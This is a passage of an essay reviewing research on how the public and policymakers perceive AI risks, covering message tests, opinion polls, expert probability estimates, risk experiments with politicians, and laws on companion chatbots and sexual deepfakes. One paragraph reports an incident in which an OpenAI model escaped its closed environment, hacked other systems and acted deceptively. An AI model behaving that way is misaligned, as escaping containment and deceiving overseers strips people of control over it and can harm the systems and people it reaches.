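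The study had no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an answer may feel some pressure to give it, even in an anonymous poll.

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It is also a reason for caution, because experts disagree widely about this probability, and a newcomer who learns more about the debate could reasonably become less certain. An hour with one advocate and a moderator may have clarified one side's case without giving people a better idea of how uncertain the answer is.

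### Near harms against distant ones

Other studies compare AI harms to find out which would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

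Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. They suggest that talk of extinction fails because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of these explains reactions to AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a middling score, which counts against the first explanation because they are also about mass death. People may find existential risk less believable than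 an attack with a weapon they have heard of.

The results also partly separate vividness from nearness. The worst-performing message on mental health was a very short story about someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real. It did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole theme. For jobs and children, plain statements of the risk did better than emotional storytelling. A plain description of a near harm seems to have worked better than a vivid story about a harm that most people didn't expect to suffer.

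A forced choice only ranks messages, so last place doesn't show that a message has no effect. Someone who would sign a petition about any of the six themes still has to call some of them least compelling. Participants also didn't have to act on any of the messages. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely thought of political action, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the results, since they want campaigners to mobilise the public around everyday harms.

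Their only evidence about behaviour is Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after AI researchers and executives signed the well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk. They rose in August 2025, when news outlets reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This fits the idea that people respond to a vivid case that feels close to their own lives, but searches measure curiosity rather than support, and search interest fades quickly.

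*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show which harms led people to sign.

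In both studies, messages about extinction mobilised people least. Messages about jobs came first in the American study but well behind those about the environment in the British one, partly because the American study, by Trippenbach and colleagues, had no environmental messages. The results may also depend on the news. The British trial coincided with a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images, and anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments that week.

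A false message can do as well in a message test as a true one. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by the technology think tank ITIF, describes how the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested a political advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF objects that no credible research supports a figure close to that. The firm was measuring whether the script moved voters towards Democratic candidates, not whether its claims were true.

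### Warnings and incidents

It is hard to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction, partly because human extinction has never happened. The message-testing firm Engagious found one way around this by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans recorded their reactions to a script about AI risk as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

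Before the August round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

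Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures or sample size, and the two rounds involved separate sessions. Engagious also made other changes to the script that could have helped, such as admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising.

Even if the incident did persuade people, it may not be an example of the fear-of-flying pattern. The account was more vivid than a list of worried executives, but it also contained better evidence. Someone who doubted that an AI system could break out of a restricted environment had good reason to reconsider after learning that one had. To measure the effect of vividness, Engagious would have had to test both a dramatic and a dull description of the same incident.

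Participants may not have needed to become more worried about catastrophe to support safety policies. In the first round, they supported all six safety policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a requirement that companies be able to switch off their AI in a crisis.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

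If present harms move people more than extinction does, talking about extinction might waste attention that should go to those harms. This objection was common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop discussing AI doomsday while AI poses risks today and said that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords considered the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

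*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on ordinary people in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some people read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

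People then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
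|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

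The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause existential harm. If they had distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly. The exception was the rated impact of present harms in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points. This fall only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The margin of error there runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one but not a small one.

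Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, which is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps many people rated bias and job losses so high that the ten-point scale left little room above them. The similar ratings may also be an example of the numbing that Slovic and colleagues describe.

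The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, that a person who reads about extinction immediately stops caring about bias or misinformation. Critics usually worry instead about competition for scarce things such as parliamentary time, research money and front-page space. A person can rate two problems as serious without giving up anything, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank harms, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes describes the result modestly, as evidence that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

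### The experiment nobody has run

In these studies, making a message more vivid appears to do little when its subject stays the same. Naming a victim added 0.06 points of concern, human-like wording added almost nothing, and a small dramatic story did worse than plain statements. The substance of a message had clearer effects, both in headlines about existential threats and in a packet of warnings.

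People repeatedly preferred messages about jobs, children or the environment to messages about extinction, which makes the case for nearness look stronger. But jobs and extinction differ in how likely they seem, how familiar they are and what people think anyone could do about them, as well as in how soon they might happen. No study made the same AI harm seem nearer to some participants than to others. Ashkinaze and colleagues did vary how close the same problem felt, but they studied science funding and satellites instead of AI, and making a problem feel closer didn't reliably change attitudes.

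Even a large effect of vividness would not have shown that people react to AI as the traveller reacts to planes, because the traveller is afraid despite knowing the odds. In nearly all these experiments, people rated their concern, said what would persuade them or estimated the risk themselves. A message that raises someone's estimate from 10% to 20% may have misled or taught them, but it has not made them ignore a probability. AI Impacts came nearest to testing this by giving some people the experts' figure of 5%, but it did not vary how vividly it described the danger.

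A direct test would need four groups. Two would read a plain description of an AI catastrophe and two a vivid one. In each pair, one group would learn that a panel of experts put the chance at 1%, and the other that the panel put it at 10%. Everyone would then say how much they would pay each year in higher prices for rules that removed the danger. Suppose that readers of the plain version would pay $20 at 1% and $100 at 10%. If readers of the vivid version would pay $90 and $110, the vivid description would have made them much less sensitive to the odds, as Sunstein's idea of probability neglect predicts. If they would pay $40 and $200, they would care more about the danger but be just as sensitive to the odds, since both amounts rise fivefold.

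The researchers would also have to ask people what probability they believed after reading. Someone who read the vivid version might reject the experts' 1% and believe the risk was 10%. A payment of $90 would then reflect a higher estimate rather than neglect of the odds.

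## What surveys show about worry, priority and estimated risk

Pollsters haven't run that experiment either, because they rarely tell people the odds. They ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, how worried people are about it, and how important it is compared with other problems. People who overweight catastrophic AI risk should worry about it more, or rank it higher, than their own estimate of the odds justifies, and people who underweight it should do the opposite. News stories usually quote only one of these measures, so the same public can look terrified in one story and indifferent in another.

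### How worried people are

In early April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-five percent were concerned, including 18% who were very concerned. Another 38% were not very concerned or not concerned at all, and the rest were unsure.

YouGov also asked about 15 other harms from AI. For each, at least twice as many people were very concerned as for extinction, from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for deepfakes. People might answer this way because they react most to harms they have already seen, or because they calmly judge that deepfakes are certain and extinction is very unlikely. But extinction is so much worse that someone who multiplied severity by probability would worry more about deepfakes only if they thought extinction extremely unlikely.

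Concern in a poll is also a weak measure of immediate emotion. When YouGov asked people how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared". Many of the people who tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction are probably reporting a judgement rather than the kind of fear a frightened traveller feels about flying.

Worry about extinction has not risen steadily. In November 2023, 43% of Americans were concerned when YouGov (2023) asked the same question. A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and by April 2026 it had risen to 45%. The share who were very concerned was 18% in both 2023 and 2026, although AI systems had become far more capable in between. The dip is consistent with a panic that faded after the public warnings of 2023, but without an earlier figure we can't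 tell whether those warnings had raised worry.

In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If people judge AI by experience, regular use should make them less concerned. The survey doesn't show that using AI makes anyone more worried, because the frequent users of 2023 were early adopters who had probably read more about AI than other people. But it counts against the idea that familiarity has reassured the heaviest users.

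### How likely people think it is

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). But in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

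Concern is unlikely to have halved in eight months when Americans were generally becoming warier of AI. The difference probably comes from the questions, since "destroy humanity" could include a catastrophe that some people survive. Other pollsters have got both lower and higher figures. YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether future AI systems could threaten human survival.

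| Poll of Americans | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| YouGov, 2023 | At least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that it "will cause" the end of the human race | 45% |
| SmarterArticles, on an October 2025 poll | At least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
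| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that it "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% |

The wording can explain much of this range. Someone can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival while believing the chance is one in a million. Asking people to pick three causes from a list measures how they rank the causes, not how probable they think each one is, so whether they pick AI also depends on how they see the other causes. In the 2025 poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

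More specific questions can also produce more concern. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% said so about AI. The four-point gap is within the polls' margins of error, but the first figure should have been clearly higher, because "a technology" includes AI as well as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. People made the same mistake with flight insurance.

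These problems remain when surveys ask for a number. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A writer could make the public look complacent by citing the first figure or alarmed by citing the second.

The answer options also affect the results. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares counted everyone who chose the lowest range, "under 5%", as saying 2.5%, so a person who put the risk at one in a million counted as one in 40 in the average. Letting people type their own number avoids this, but it encourages round figures such as 50%, which some people use to mean that they have no idea.

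### What specialists estimate

The best-known figure from specialists comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. As Kestin and Soares report, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

The public therefore seems to think catastrophe is more likely than AI researchers do. The public's median estimate in the Rethink Priorities survey was 15%, three times the researchers' median, even though it covered only extinction and the researchers' estimate also included disempowerment. Comparing the public's median with the researchers' mean would wrongly suggest that the two groups agree.

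Other specialists disagree with the researchers, so these results don't show that the public is wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The participants exchanged arguments for months but ended almost as far apart as they began.

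More recently, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within ten years. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers a much longer period, the 78 years to 2100. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.05% a decade, roughly a two-hundredth of Hubinger's figure. The even spread is an assumption, and people who expect a catastrophe often expect it early. The superforecasters also made their estimates before the rapid progress of the past four years and might give different ones now.

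Many public polls on AI risk don't specify a time frame. A person who thinks AI will probably end humanity in 500 years and a person who expects it in five can both answer "likely", although only the second has much reason to be afraid today.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. If these are mostly the same people as the 27% who thought extinction likely, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two.

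About 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Both figures are rough because of rounding, but people who think AI is likely to end humanity seem hardly more inclined to make it a priority than people who don't.

This is the clearest sign in any of the polls that people underweight catastrophe, because it compares their priorities with their own beliefs, whatever the true odds are. But there are other possible explanations. Some voters may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that no politician could prevent it. Others may have ticked "likely" without much conviction, in which case the low priority they gave AI better reflects what they believe.

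Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects of AI in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which have had the most exposure to AI. That fits the idea that people respond to near harms, but it could also be because voters had better evidence of job losses in those two industries.

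Europeans gave AI a low priority too. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Sixty percent were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. But they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems.

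Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as part of these other problems. A worker who fears that a chatbot will take their job may name unemployment as the most important issue, and the survey then records no priority for AI. This could hide a lot of concern about jobs and mental health. Concern about extinction is less likely to be hidden this way, because war is the only other item on the list where a person would naturally put it.

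AI risk looks like a much higher priority when survey respondents don't have to choose between problems. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without giving any other problem a lower priority. Agreement also depends on who is asked, since only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024.

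People can rank AI low among their priorities and still support action on it. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Voters often strongly support a policy without basing their vote on it, which gives politicians more freedom to ignore them.

### What people search for

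Google searches offer a rough measure of priority that doesn't rely on polls. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when researchers and executives signed their statement on extinction risk, but even then there were few. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches.

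Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to the deaths of a Belgian man, a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, respectively. The last rise was by far the largest, and the only one that coincided with a clear rise in searches for "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly then, which seems to have been a by-product of the same news.

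The two earlier deaths were also vivid, but neither was followed by a noticeable rise in searches about regulation, so vividness alone is less likely to explain the increase. The third case led to a lawsuit and came when many more people were using chatbots, so the subject may have mattered to them for reasons other than how moving the story was.

### Before and after September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that neither it nor OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, was acting responsibly. Hubinger's estimate followed within days. According to SmarterArticles, CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios all covered it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter added that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, a qualification that headlines can easily omit.

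If vividness and immediacy drive worry, this news should have increased it, because the warnings came from named insiders and one of them put the danger within ten years. But a rise in worry would not show that people had overreacted. A researcher giving up a well-paid job to issue a warning is some evidence that the danger is real, and people who hadn't known about such disagreements inside the companies had reason to change their minds.

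Worry does seem to have increased. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes the same trend in Britain after the warnings. It is harder to say how much the warnings contributed, because Americans were already becoming more negative about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also described growing worry, especially among the young.

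One question allows a direct comparison between March and late September. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier Quinnipiac release, had already described views of AI as souring that spring. But the repeated question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without thinking any worse of a chatbot they use to draft emails.

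Americans' answers suggested worry rather than panic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most people were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. More people were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33%).

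The headlines were more dramatic. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared two days earlier and probably concern the same poll. The Express Tribune described about two-thirds of people as seeing a moderate risk, which is far from terror. It also doesn't prove that people's estimates had risen since the Yahoo survey found 53% the year before, because rating a risk as moderate is different from calling an outcome likely.

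Political loyalty seems to have affected who became worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In the September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about a technology ending humanity in March, before Coxon resigned. Liberals and conservatives had access to much the same alarming news for three years, but only liberals became more worried, so a theory that vivid news frightens everyone can't fully explain the change.

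Worry about AI probably rose in September 2026, but by an unknown amount. There seem to be no matching polls from before and after the resignation that would show whether people changed their estimates of the risk or gave AI a higher priority. The latest poll discussed here came out on 30 September, three weeks after the resignation, which is too soon to know whether the extra worry lasted.

### Can people worry too much about unknown odds?

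Fear of flying counts as an error because the risk is known to be small. For AI catastrophe, a superforecaster's estimate and a safety researcher's can differ by a factor of 200. So finding that 45% or even 73% of Americans are concerned about extinction doesn't show that they overweight the risk. It is sensible for someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate to be very worried.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because even the low estimates are high compared with the risk of flying. For a population of about 340 million Americans, a 0.38% chance that everyone dies by 2100 equals about 17,000 expected deaths a year, a little under half the number who die on the roads. Flying kills about 23 passengers a year at the 2023 rate. For AI extinction to be as small a danger to Americans, its probability by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 190,000. Some sceptics do think it is that unlikely,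 or impossible. They may be right, but they have no equivalent of the crash records that show flying is safe.

This calculation counts a death in 2090 the same as a death tomorrow and ignores everyone not yet born, so people with different values could reasonably worry more or less than it implies. It also doesn't support the view that the public worries too little. If the sceptics are right, the 6% of voters who rank AI among their top two issues may be too many.

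People's behaviour doesn't show how afraid they are of AI either. SmarterArticles asks how believing that extinction is possible affects people who still go to work and use chatbots, which 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found at least somewhat helpful. A traveller who is afraid of flying can avoid the plane by driving. But someone who gives up chatbots loses a useful tool and is just as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before, so people could carry on as normal however afraid they are.

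Researchers don't need to know the right odds to test whether people respond when the stated odds change. In a 2023 poll that comes close to such a test, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons, AI and an alien invasion. Since all nine would end in extinction, people who weighed only probability and severity should have been most concerned about the causes they thought most likely. The rankings by concern and by likelihood differed somewhat, so something besides likelihood was affecting concern, though not necessarily vividness. For example, an "act of god" ranked third by likelihood, and a believer might expect one without dreading it.

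A pollster could improve on an ordinary survey by telling respondents the estimated odds of a particular AI outcome. Half the sample would read a low estimate from superforecasters, and the other half a higher one from AI researchers. People who believed the higher estimate should rank AI higher among the government's priorities. If they didn't, they would be giving the odds too little weight.

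## How policymakers have reacted to AI harms

A legislator who misjudges the danger from AI may write the mistake into law, where it affects more people than a voter's misjudgment would. People often assume that officials are calmer about risk than the public because they have advisers and experience. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving politicians and their staff the same problems they give students.

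### Politicians and odds

Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, asked Dutch members of parliament to choose between gambles. The politicians departed from conventional theory as prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* reports that politicians were less inclined than students to overweight very small odds, the error most like the traveller's. *How politicians make decisions under risk* also reports that politicians seemed more rational than students, though still not fully rational. Students are younger than politicians, so these comparisons may be a poor guide to how politicians compare with other adults.

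Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, compared politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens and found that the wording of a problem about a disease affected both groups about equally. Participants chose between a response with a certain result and a gamble that would save as many people on average. According to the study's supporting materials, 41% of politicians chose the gamble when the question described lives saved, and 80% did when it described deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%.

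In another problem, a government loan programme had not recovered all of the $500 million invested in it, and officials wanted $100 million more. Eighty-four percent of politicians voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as a stronger tendency to throw good money after bad. But the officials also predicted that the extra money would recover all the losses, so voting yes made sense for anyone who believed them. Moreover, 81% of politicians voted yes when the programme was $200 million short and 86% when it was $50 million short, whereas people chasing a loss should have been keener to continue when it was larger.

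Vis and Stolwijk found a more worrying error among Dutch local councillors. They asked councillors and students how important it was to deal with a group of people causing a nuisance, and how much to spend on it. Students wanted to spend more on a group of 53 than on a group of 23, but councillors did not, even though they agreed that the budgets should differ. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that councillors set such budgets so often that they answered by habit, while students had to think. An official with the same habit might respond to an AI harm without much regard for how many people it affects.

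The overall record suggests that politicians are not very different from everyone else. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, describe a review of experiments on both political elites and citizens. The two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Samples of politicians are often small, so the review probably missed some real differences, but it should have detected a large and general advantage for elites.

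### Officials and evidence

Politicians depend on professional staff, who might catch their mistakes. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In a similar disease problem, 22% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved and 65% when they were described in terms of deaths.

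Banuri and colleagues also gave staff a table of study results. Some staff read that it showed the effects of a skin cream, and others read that it showed the effects of raising the minimum wage. The numbers were the same, and interpreting them correctly required comparing proportions instead of raw counts. 65% of staff gave the right answer about the skin cream, but only 45% did about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. People were more likely to be right when the data fit their views on inequality.

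Discussion may reduce some of these errors. When economists at the British department worked in pairs, their accuracy on the table improved by 12%, though they had also seen the problem before. Working in pairs did not reduce the effect of wording on the disease problem. A committee may therefore correct a misread statistic but still be swayed by whether a witness describes AI rules by the lives saved or the lives lost.

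Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined how far policymakers, aid staff and researchers change their minds when they see a new study. The right amount depends on how precise the study is. In the standard rule for combining evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's standard deviation is 3, k is 0.1 and the estimate should rise only to 2.2.

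People paid too little attention to this difference, and good news changed their views more than bad news did. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these habits could make people overestimate a programme's effect by almost 10% and make their range of likely results 31% too narrow. The three groups did not differ significantly in either habit, but policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Everyone did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval.

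If officials treat evidence about AI in the same way, they will give a small, noisy study nearly as much weight as a large one. It is harder to predict whether they would give more weight to good or bad news, because the experiment was about programmes that many officials hoped would work.

These experiments give little reason to think that policymakers avoid the errors the public makes. But none of the experiments frightened the participants, so they don't show how a vivid danger affects a politician who knows the odds.

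### Stories sent to legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that did use vivid stories about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only a description of the organisation behind the emails.

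*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, too small a difference to show that stories work better. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. An assistant may have clicked on the policymaker's behalf, and a click is weak evidence of how a policymaker would vote. But the result resembles those from message tests on the public, in which vivid versions did only slightly better than plain ones.

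### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. The case became widely known that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for it.

California's senate had already passed SB 243 when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from the state, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide that April. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill seven weeks later, and it took effect in January 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 243 required companies to tell users they were talking to an AI and to adopt protocols for suicide and self-harm. Companies that knew a user was a child also had to take steps to prevent sexual content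 and remind the child every three hours to take a break.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors. Both bills responded to the same tragedies, so the vividness of the deaths can't explain why he signed only the milder one.

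A stronger law followed on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam's mother, Maria Raine, holding his photograph at the event. Adam's Law was one of 13 bills Newsom signed that day. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) refers to the "horror stories" behind some of them.

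Companies will have to work out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and submit to independent audits. If a child seems in imminent danger of suicide, the company must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

It is unclear how common the harm is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. But around one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product that popular will have many users in crisis, whether or not it harms them. OpenAI published its estimate two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, so legislators did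 not have it when they passed the bill.

### Sexual deepfakes

People have used AI to put women's faces into pornography since at least 2017. In autumn 2023, girls at schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had made fake nude images of them. One of the Texas girls, Elliston Berry, spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images of her. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Melania Trump campaigned for it, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

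The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces that rule.

This harm appears to be common, so a legislator who reacted to Berry's story would not have been reacting to a rare event. For a 2025 report, the child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said they had been the target of a deepfake nude. That figure depends on who agreed to answer, but even a much lower rate would mean hundreds of thousands of victims.

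### Catastrophe without a victim

Legislators who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe could not name a victim. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. Developers could also have been sued if their models caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

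Newsom vetoed the bill that September, ten days after he signed two bills against sexual deepfakes. He objected that the vetoed bill targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". His stated reasons suggest that he wasn't ignoring the risks he couldn't picture, although it may look as if he was.

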